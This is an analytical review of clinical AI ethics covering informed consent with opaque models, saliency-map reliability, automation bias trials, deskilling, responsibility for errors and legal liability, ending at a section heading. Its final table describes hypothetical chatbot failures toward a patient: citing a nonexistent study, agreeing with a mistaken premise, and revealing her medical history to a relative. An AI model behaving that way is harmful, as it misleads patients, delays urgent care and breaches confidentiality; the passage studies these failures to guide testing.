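1. Consent to a treatment is valid only if the patient has the material information, meaning whatever a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision.
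2. How the doctor or the software arrived at the recommendation is material information.
3. If the recommendation came from an opaque model, nobody can give the patient that information.
4. Therefore, a patient who agrees to treatment on an opaque model's recommendation has not given valid consent.

Some writers conclude that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI and to have a human do the work instead.

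The requirement to disclose material information is uncontroversial. *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* notes that the term "informed consent" came from court cases about information that doctors had withheld. The argument that opaque models undermine informed consent is strongest when the doctor would not have recommended the treatment without the model. By contrast, a surgeon who sees a tumour on the scan and recommends removing it for that reason can explain her recommendation even if the software that also flagged it is opaque. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, complain that many writers treat using unexplainable AI as if it meant letting the AI decide.

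### London's reply

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found no consensus. They identify the philosopher Alex John London as the leading opponent of the requirement. London argued in 2019 that medical knowledge of causes is still at an early stage, so doctors often have to use treatments because evidence shows they work, without knowing why. Lithium, metformin and paracetamol are common examples in this debate. Patients validly consent to lithium once they know its risks and benefits, and on this view they can consent to an opaque model's recommendation in the same way.

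A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more than the tumour, because they believed that taking out more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this belief was false.

The comparison with lithium has a weakness, however, because how a drug works in the body is a different question from why a doctor chose it for a particular patient. A psychiatrist who cannot fully explain how lithium works can still say that she prescribed it because of the patient's diagnosis and because he resembles the people in the trials. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote makes this point, adding that a doctor would reconsider if the trials had included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity. If an opaque model had picked the drug, the psychiatrist could not say why it was chosen.

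A patient also cannot learn from a model's average reliability whether it has failed in her case. London's supporters can answer that drug trials also measure averages, and that nobody knows in advance whether lithium will help a given person. But a doctor can watch how a patient responds to lithium and stop it if it isn't helping, whereas a wrong "no cancer" result may go unnoticed until the disease has spread. A drug's effects may also vary less between hospitals than a model's accuracy does. Another critic in the review cites a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists in development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

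Blackman and Veerapen reply that a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data, as she would with the people in a drug trial. This works for age or sex, but it would not have worked for the model that missed collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains, because the dataset did not record who had a drain.

They also argue that an explanation is pointless when a doctor has no other information about which treatment to choose, because she could not assess it. This goes too far, because general knowledge is sometimes enough to assess an explanation. A family doctor who cannot recognise an early melanoma still knows that a pen mark is not a sign of cancer, so she would discount the result if she learned that the software had flagged a mole because of the pen mark around it.

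London is therefore right that consent does not require an account of a model's inner workings. But a patient does need to know roughly how often the model is wrong for people like her, and whether anything suggests it may be wrong in her case. The factors behind a recommendation are material to her consent when they could reveal such a sign of error.

### Explaining a model after the fact

Several methods are meant to supply those factors without simplifying the model. One of them, SHAP, takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and attributes part of it to each of her characteristics. If the average predicted risk of a heart attack is 10% and hers is 30%, SHAP might attribute 12 of the extra 20 percentage points to her age, five to her blood pressure and three to smoking.

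For images, the usual method is a saliency map, a picture of which parts of the scan influenced the result. As *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes, the simplest kind uses the same derivatives that developers compute when they train a neural network. If $S$ is the model's score for pneumonia and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, the map's value at that pixel is:

$$m_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

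To make a saliency map, software measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then colours the pixels that would change the score most. If the score is more sensitive to the hospital's label in the corner of the image than to anything in the lungs, the software colours the label.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image the model's score is sensitive to, but not what the model has detected there. A bright patch over a collapsed lung might reflect the collapse or the chest drain beside it. The map is also based on derivatives, which describe only the effect of small changes. Suppose the score is the smaller of 1 and $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ measure two signs of pneumonia and both equal 1. A slight change in either sign leaves the score at 1, so both derivatives are zero and the map is blank, even though these signs are the only reason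 for the score. Researchers designed a variant called integrated gradients partly to address this problem.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested three saliency methods, including integrated gradients, on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and the researchers checked whether the brightest point on each heat map fell inside the outline. The best method's hit rate was on average 29% lower than a separate group of radiologists' rate, and 66% lower for lung lesions. The model detected medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well (AUROC 0.97), but the brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. On a stricter measure of overlap, the maps beat the radiologists for two findings but did worse on average. The published version of the study covered seven methods, according to Harvard Medical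 School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

These results may mean either that the maps misrepresent what the model relied on, or that they correctly show it relied on something other than the device. A doctor looking at one patient's map cannot tell which is true.

Critics doubt that such methods could ever be fully faithful to the model they explain. Hatherley and colleagues quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model, which would make the model unnecessary. They also cite an experiment in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models.

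In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued against relying on these explanations for individual patients. According to Hatherley and colleagues, part of their argument is that knowing how a model reached an answer does not show that the answer is true. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which covers a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems instead. This makes sense because an auditor can look at a thousand maps. If most of them highlight the corner label, she has good evidence of a shortcut, even if many of the individual maps are misleading. A doctor has only one map, which may be misleading. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* says a map can create an "illusion of interpretability", especially when it highlights where the doctor expected to find disease.

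Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet people find them useful. They cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the opaque system alone. The radiologists were also more likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. Doctors can therefore sometimes tell a patient something about how an opaque model reached its recommendation, but for a single scan, that explanation is often too uncertain to be the basis for consent.

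### An opaque model that is right more often

Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque model that is right 95% of the time and an interpretable one that is right 90% of the time. For every 1,000 patients, the opaque model makes 50 errors and the interpretable one makes 100.

London would advise using the opaque model, because choosing a less accurate one exposes patients to avoidable harm. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Blackman and Veerapen identify as London's main opponent, wants to add explainability to the four principles of medical ethics, which favours the interpretable model. Someone concerned mainly with consent might tell patients both figures and let them choose.

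Another possibility is to ask how many errors remain after doctors have reviewed the answers. Let $c_O$ be the share of the opaque model's errors that doctors catch, and $c_I$ the share of the interpretable model's errors. The interpretable model leaves fewer errors if $100(1-c_I) < 50(1-c_O)$, or:

$$c_I > \frac{1+c_O}{2}$$

If doctors catch 20% of the opaque model's errors, they would have to catch more than 60% of the interpretable model's, without overruling its correct answers, for the interpretable model to result in fewer errors. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to distinguish accurate from inaccurate predictions, so a hospital should not assume such a large difference without testing it. On these figures, the opaque model therefore seems the better choice for diagnosis. The case for the interpretable model is stronger when a hospital rations places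 in a programme, because people who are refused need to be able to check the criterion.

It is less clear how often hospitals face this choice. Zhang and Zhang report a consensus among computer scientists that the best-performing algorithms are the least transparent. Rudin disagrees. According to Blackman and Veerapen, she argues that many apparently powerful models have merely overfitted to benchmark data, and that an interpretable model may perform more consistently in new settings. Blackman and Veerapen reply that interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model cannot be better than the best model overall. This is true, but the two could be equally good. The argument also concerns the best models that could exist, while hospitals have to choose among the few that do exist.

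Using a transparent model has sometimes meant giving up accuracy. In a well-known pneumonia project, researchers chose a transparent model that they could correct over a more accurate neural network. But developers are now designing image models, such as *MedicalPatchNet* for chest X-rays, to be interpretable from the start. A hospital can test both transparent and opaque models on its own patients to find out whether it has to accept lower accuracy.

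### Does opacity mainly hide other failures?

The pneumonia researchers made their choice because asthma appeared in their data to protect people from dying of pneumonia. Hospitals had treated patients with asthma so aggressively that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home might have sent away people who needed intensive care. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to judge who needs that care. He is right, but a doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score would have had a reason not to use it that way.

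Explanations have exposed other faults. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a review of COVID-19 models in which saliency maps showed that many relied on irrelevant features of chest X-rays, such as the marker for a portable scanner.

But researchers found several of the most serious faults in medical AI without looking inside the model or needing explanations of its outputs. They compared outputs with patients' records or images, which revealed the cost algorithm's bias, the sepsis cases that Epic's model missed and the failure on patients without chest drains. Secrecy about a model's performance may therefore hide more faults than its complexity does, and it is much easier to remedy.

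Opacity can matter to a patient even when it is unlikely to be hiding a serious fault. Thorough local testing may have shown that a model is accurate and well calibrated for patients like her, but if it ranks her too low to receive a transplant, she may still reasonably ask why. She might want to check that the ranking reflects something relevant, or argue that this factor shouldn't count against her.

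### Contesting a decision

Consent protects patients when a doctor offers them treatment. If a model leaves a patient out of a programme, she has nothing to consent to, so she needs a way to contest the decision.

To contest a refusal, a patient first has to know that there was a decision and that AI contributed to it. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that hospitals rarely tell patients even when AI has contributed materially to a finding, and argues that patients who know can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. She also needs to see her data, in case the record is wrong, and the rule that turned her score into a refusal. Finally, she needs a reviewer who can examine her case independently, rather than just run the same model again, and who has the authority to change the outcome.

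The hypothetical patient described earlier missed a place in a care programme because her predicted cost was too low. The prediction was correct, and a full account of the arithmetic would only confirm this. She needs to know that the programme selects people by expected spending instead of illness, which the hospital can tell her in one sentence, however complex the model is. She could then object to the policy, but she would need figures for many patients to show that it disadvantages her group. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* similarly holds that publishing an algorithm's code is not enough, and recommends audits that can detect discrimination and leave a record of how the system made its decisions.

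Blackman and Veerapen report that supporters of explainability think justice entitles patients to understand and appeal against decisions about their care. Opponents reply that fairness requires good reasons and a chance to challenge them, and that hospitals can provide both without explainable tools. The opponents are right when a doctor can reassess the patient and give independent reasons for the decision. Their argument is weaker when a hospital ranks patients only by a model's score, because a reviewer then has no other reason to offer.

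### What patients want to know

In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) gave 1,185 American adults six medical scenarios, such as a possible lung cancer on an X-ray. In each, the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor using a simple risk calculator or a doctor using AI. The odds that a participant trusted the recommendation rather than distrusted it were 41% lower with AI than with the calculator. For example, if 80% of those with an opinion trusted the recommendation made with the calculator, about 70% would trust the one made with AI. The odds that a participant was willing to follow the advice were only 16% lower with AI.

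The researchers told participants that calculators can easily explain their predictions and that AI cannot always do so. This suggests that people value explanations, but calculators are also simpler and more familiar, so the study cannot isolate the effect of opacity. Participants' answers were also inconsistent, because they trusted the doctor alone most, yet the largest group said they would prefer a doctor who used a calculator.

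Patients disagree about disclosure too. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (2025), 31 of 42 heart patients thought it important for a provider to explain how an AI result had led to a decision, and 28 wanted a say in whether to use AI at all. But in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), many patients did not think doctors always had to tell them about using AI. One said he doesn't ask a plumber which tools the plumber uses. Of the 18 radiologists in *From resistance to reliance* (2026), 10 thought patients should be informed and able to consent, while 5 saw no need if a radiologist had checked the result.

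Telling patients that AI was used may have few drawbacks. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025) found that disclosing AI's role in writing a message did not greatly reduce patients' satisfaction, and that they preferred the shortest wording. The finding is weaker evidence about disclosure in diagnosis, where patients have more at stake.

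Some evidence suggests that explanations help lay people. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 online workers to judge whether excerpts from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. Those who saw an explanation with the AI's prediction did better. Explanations also made people more likely to correct a wrong first impression, even when the AI was wrong too. The study did not test whether explanations help people decide on their own treatment.

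In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers gave clinicians a system that predicted the risk of cerebral palsy and deliberately left out explanations to see what the clinicians would ask for. The developers expected questions about the system's inner workings, but the clinicians wanted to compare its prediction with their own observations. Other clinicians may want the same from an explanation, and a doctor who can make this comparison is also better able to give her patient reasons.

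### Duties to disclose and explain

The law currently requires disclosure more clearly than it requires explanation. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required since 2 August 2026 that patients be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

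Elsewhere, much depends on ordinary consent law. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that existing legal concepts, such as material risk and reasonable alternatives, are expected to cover AI, based on legal analyses from the United States, Britain and Germany. These concepts may require fuller disclosure while a system is still experimental. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* proposes a practical test, which has no legal force. AI's influence is material if its output is a reason for choosing, excluding or prioritising a treatment, or for deciding how urgent care is. By this test, a doctor should tell the patient about software that selected radiotherapy but need not mention a spelling checker.

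Rights to an explanation are narrower. Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask what part certain high-risk systems played in a decision that significantly affects them. It covers stand-alone systems that prioritise emergency patients or assess eligibility for public healthcare, but it does not cover AI merely because it is part of a medical device. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the law firm Cooley gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These include the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk, so the right to an explanation will probably have little practical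 effect before December 2027.

The EU's disclosure rule also fits the consent argument poorly, because it depends on whether a patient interacts with the software, not on how much the software affects her treatment. She must be told that a chatbot booking her appointment is AI, but Article 50(1) does not require her doctor to mention a model that chose her radiotherapy.

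## Clinicians' reliance on AI and responsibility for errors

Medical AI generally helps people to diagnose and leaves the final decision to them, according to Zhang and Zhang. If software selects radiotherapy, for example, the doctor can reject that choice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an exception, a system for diabetic eye disease that met its targets in a trial of 900 people without a specialist checking its results. But in most of medicine, a wrong output injures a patient only if a clinician acts on it or fails to notice what it missed. The number of injuries therefore depends on how many of the software's errors clinicians catch, and working with the software may make them catch fewer.

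### Automation bias, complacency and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. A radiologist shows it if she notices a suspicious shadow on a scan but dismisses it because the software rated the scan normal. Complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right. After a month in which the software made no mistakes, the radiologist may look at the scans it clears so briefly that she misses such a shadow. Deskilling is a decline in what she can do without the software. It does the most damage when the software breaks down or she moves to a hospital that doesn't have it.

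These problems probably need different remedies. Teaching the radiologist to question the software may help with automation bias, but not if she never looked at the scan properly. A hospital could discourage complacency by adding scans with known fractures to those the software cleared, and it could protect skills by having her read some scans unaided. The causes are hard to tell apart, because a hospital's records may show that she didn't report a fracture on a cleared scan, but not whether she saw it before accepting the software's result.

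In the X-ray example, clinicians caught 60% of the reader's 50 misses, and five patients suffered lasting injury. If clinicians come to rely on the reader and catch only 30%, 35 patients go home untreated and about nine suffer lasting injury (35 × 0.25 = 8.75). Testing the software alone would not reveal this increase, because the model's sensitivity is still 90%. The developer would have to raise the sensitivity to about 94.3% to bring the number of injuries back to five.

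### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw nine written cases based on real patients, according to The Hospitalist. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that three of the cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, or saliency map, of the X-ray.

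Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, report that clinicians' accuracy was about 73% without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps as explanations, while biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not significantly reduce this drop, even when they highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heat maps brought no further significant gain.

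The JAMA figures allow a rough estimate of how much bias would cancel out the benefit of AI. If a share $q$ of cases come with biased predictions and the rest with accurate ones, AI without heat maps helps on average when:

$$2.9(1-q) > 11.3q$$

This holds when $q$ is below about 20%. But if the model is biased only against patients over 80, younger patients get the benefit and older ones suffer the errors.

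Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These drops are probably larger than those in ordinary practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products and no patient's care depended on the answers. Physicians may also be no more easily misled by AI than by colleagues. In another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice misled physicians to a similar degree whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

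A system can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag something. In a 2026 study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This drop is close to the hypothetical fall from 60% to 30% in the X-ray example, although the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

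### Wrong advice from language models

When a language model gives a diagnosis with reasons, a doctor may need to repeat much of the reasoning to check it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training in the use and limits of AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

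Physicians given unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Training therefore did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to test this. It also had no group working without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone.

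Developers often add citations so that doctors can check a model's answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

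The citations helped most when the model was right. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one source did. The numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned, so the misleading ones may have come with harder questions. Still, these physicians read the sources, as hospitals tell doctors to do, and were misled by them, so their errors did not come simply from failing to look for contrary evidence. A rule that doctors must check citations will not prevent errors of this kind.

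There is less evidence from ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot supported patients' consultations with specialists. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that doctors weren't copying its assessments. But the trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it provides little evidence of how doctors would respond to a serious error.

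### Evidence that AI support improves care

The best evidence of benefit from AI comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Slightly fewer cancers also appeared between screening rounds, 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, which makes the higher detection rate more convincing. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of women treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

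This is consistent with the eye-tracking study. The Swedish radiologists may also have overlooked some cancers because the AI did not flag them, but if so, they found more additional cancers than they missed this way.

Results for language models are mixed. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians apparently made little use of GPT-4's better answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though the trial did not test this. If so, teaching doctors to be more sceptical of AI could prevent some errors but cause others by leading them to reject more correct suggestions.

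Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, but *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later one by Everett and colleagues. There, AI improved diagnosis both when it gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. This is some evidence that AI can also help doctors who have not yet reached their own diagnosis. Both GPT-4 and the GPT-4o model in the Pakistani trial are now old. Newer models presumably give wrong advice less often, but doctors may also check them less, so neither trial can show how many errors would reach patients today.

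Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when clinicians can check its output with little effort. A radiologist can quickly look at a region the software has marked, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis may take as long as making one. This is plausible for regions flagged wrongly, but it doesn't solve the problem of findings the software misses, because a radiologist checking a cleared mammogram has to search the whole image.

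### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as they work. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who are used to AI help perform without it. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. According to The Hospitalist, every doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

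Other explanations are possible because the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to AI at random. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. They used AI in 734 of the later procedures, and if they chose it for patients more likely to have adenomas, fewer such patients would remain among the unaided cases. The fall was also larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. One would expect this even without AI, since a centre's rate tends to return to normal after an unusually good three months.

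A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
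| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error narrowly excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. But the Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are among the polyps AI is most helpful for detecting, so it could have missed a loss of skill in finding them. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

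Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry but not yet an established effect. Even if the Polish result is right, it does not follow that hospitals should avoid AI. If AI raises the detection rate by 14.4 points when doctors use it, as in the earlier trial, and lowers it by 6 points when they don't, as in Poland, a hospital would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in at least 30% of its colonoscopies. Doctors would, however, miss more adenomas in the patients they examined without AI. A hospital could reduce this harm by auditing doctors' unaided performance, as Sánchez proposes, or by making sure that AI is available for every patient.

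### The responsibility gap

When software and a clinician together miss a disease, it may be unclear whom to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn can leave a "responsibility gap". Applied to medicine, the argument is:

1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if she could foresee and control it, or if it is her own fault that she could not.
2. No single person can foresee or control a particular output of an opaque model that learned from data.
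3. Therefore, no single person is responsible for the harm that a wrong output causes.
4. The software cannot be responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) gives the example of a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

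This radiologist may not be blameless. Suppose the AI is right in nine out of ten such disagreements. The tumour then has a 10% chance of being malignant. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, he should recommend a biopsy whenever that chance is above about 5%. His mistake was to ask only whether he or the AI was more likely to be right. A responsibility gap could still arise if the remaining risk was, say, 1%, because a careful doctor would not have ordered a biopsy either.

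The second premise is true of single errors but not of error rates. A hospital that has tested its X-ray reader can foresee that the reader will miss about one fracture in ten, though not which ones. The hospital decides whether to use the reader and how much time clinicians have to check its results. If it accepts an unreasonable rate of error, it is responsible for the injuries that follow, just as a company that sells a drug with an unacceptable rate of side effects is responsible without knowing which patients will suffer them.

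The inference from "no single person is responsible" to "nobody is responsible" is also doubtful, because several people may each have had part of the necessary knowledge and control. The developer knows how it trained the model, the hospital knows how accurate the model is on local patients, and the clinician knows what she saw on the scan. Each can be responsible for failing to do their own part. Lang and colleagues accept that people can be to blame for their own failings, but they think a gap in responsibility remains after everyone has received the blame they deserve. They want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and companies to volunteer to share responsibility for the rest, but a company can decline, which weakens the proposal.

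*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* offers a firmer basis for shared responsibility. It argues that developers who set out to influence a patient's treatment owe that patient a duty of care, much as clinicians do, whether or not they volunteer for it.

Di Nucci holds that whoever delegates a task keeps full responsibility for the result. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* similarly argues that a clinician cannot transfer accountability to a tool. But even if software cannot take any responsibility, the clinician does not necessarily bear all of it, since the hospital and the developer also made choices. Lang and colleagues add that it would be strange to blame only one of the collaborators on the grounds that the decision was collaborative.

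Some harms may be no one's fault, as when nobody could have foreseen that the reader would miss the wrist fracture, but the patient may still be owed an explanation. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) discusses the case of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. According to the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, the driver owes the family an explanation and an apology because he had a duty to avoid hitting people. Someone who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it owes neither, because he had no duty to guard against breaking vases. Doctors have a duty to guard against misdiagnosis, so a doctor who followed a wrong output can owe her patient an account of what she saw and why she trusted the software, even if she did nothing wrong.

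### Blame for errors that clinicians could not detect

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may be held liable for errors they have little control over. The person closest to an accident is the easiest to blame, but if responsibility requires foresight and control, it is unfair to blame a clinician who had neither. For example, a doctor who saw one patient at a time could not have measured how many cases Epic's first sepsis model missed, but the hospitals that used it could have.

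It would be fairer to judge clinicians against the share of the software's errors that competent clinicians catch under the same conditions, including workload. If they catch 30%, missing one is weak evidence of carelessness. A clinician who ignored an obvious fracture or an explicit warning about the software would still be at fault. The hospital has a duty to measure the catch rate and to stop relying on clinicians' checks if the rate is too low. If it knows that the checks rarely work, it may also wrong its patients by telling them that a doctor checks every result, because patients would reasonably take this as a promise of protection.

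Oversight is difficult to measure. Sánchez suggests studying how often clinicians override the software, but warns that a rate near zero may mean either that they accept all its output or that it is nearly always right. Planting errors would be more informative because the hospital would know the correct answers. However, it would need to keep the test from affecting real patients.

### The legal position in 2026

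*Artificial intelligence in health care* points out that legal liability and moral responsibility can differ. In England, whether a clinician was negligent still depends mainly on whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported what the clinician did, and whether their view stands up to logical scrutiny. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, acknowledges in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that the courts have not yet clarified how this test applies to AI. It considers claims far more likely against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against the developer.

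The guidance also tells clinicians always to check AI results before making a clinical decision. For a scan that the software has cleared, a full check would mean reading the whole scan again, which would take up much of the time the software was supposed to save. A hospital that buys AI to reduce its radiologists' workload cannot expect them to check every scan as thoroughly as before.

Developers may be hard to sue. Medical Protection's *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026) argues that AI systems probably fall outside the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products. Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products. It defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in shifting liability to developers, but its point about the Act is serious. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing product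 liability, including how it applies to AI.

NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims against NHS staff, while private doctors need their own cover. Complaints to regulators are still made against individuals. HSJ (2026) reports that the General Medical Council received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' alleged misuse of AI, two of which led to investigations. It received six more in the first half of 2026. Sánchez adds that NHS Resolution has received its first claims in which AI may have contributed to harm.

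In American malpractice cases, courts judge doctors against customary practice, but the custom for using AI is not yet settled. Sánchez notes that a doctor could therefore face a claim for following an AI's wrong advice or for rejecting its correct advice. In the European Union, the AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require human oversight, but a clinician could satisfy a badly designed rule by signing off on results without examining them.

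## Language models and agents: false statements, omissions and leaked records

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write medical advice by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. This advice is harder to check than a risk score, which can be too high or too low and which a hospital can later compare with what happened to the patient. Written advice can also state something false, leave something out or repeat a mistake in the question. Members of the public can read it without a clinician reviewing it first, so there may be nobody to catch an error before someone acts on it.

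Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has a sudden, severe headache. This can be a sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The chatbot could fail her in at least five ways.

| Failure | What the chatbot does | Harm or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: stating something that has no basis | Cites a study that does not exist as proof that such headaches are harmless | She stays at home because of false evidence, and treatment comes late |
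| Omission: leaving out something the patient needs | Recommends painkillers and rest without mentioning a possible bleed | The same delay, although every sentence is true |
| Agreement: accepting a mistaken premise | Explains how to relax, because she asked about her "stress headache" | She decides without a fact that would have changed her mind |
| Inconsistency: giving different advice when the same facts come in different words | Sends her to hospital but tells another woman with the same symptoms to lie down | The other woman's treatment comes late, for an arbitrary reason |
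| Disclosure: revealing private information | Later mentions her medical history to a relative who shares her account | A breach of confidentiality, even if nothing further happens |

These failures can overlap, but they need different tests. A fact-checker can find a fabrication by looking up the answer's claims. To find an omission, a reviewer must know what a good answer would have contained. Researchers can detect agreement and inconsistency only by comparing answers to several versions of a question, and they can detect disclosure only if they know which information was private.

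### Fabrication and omission

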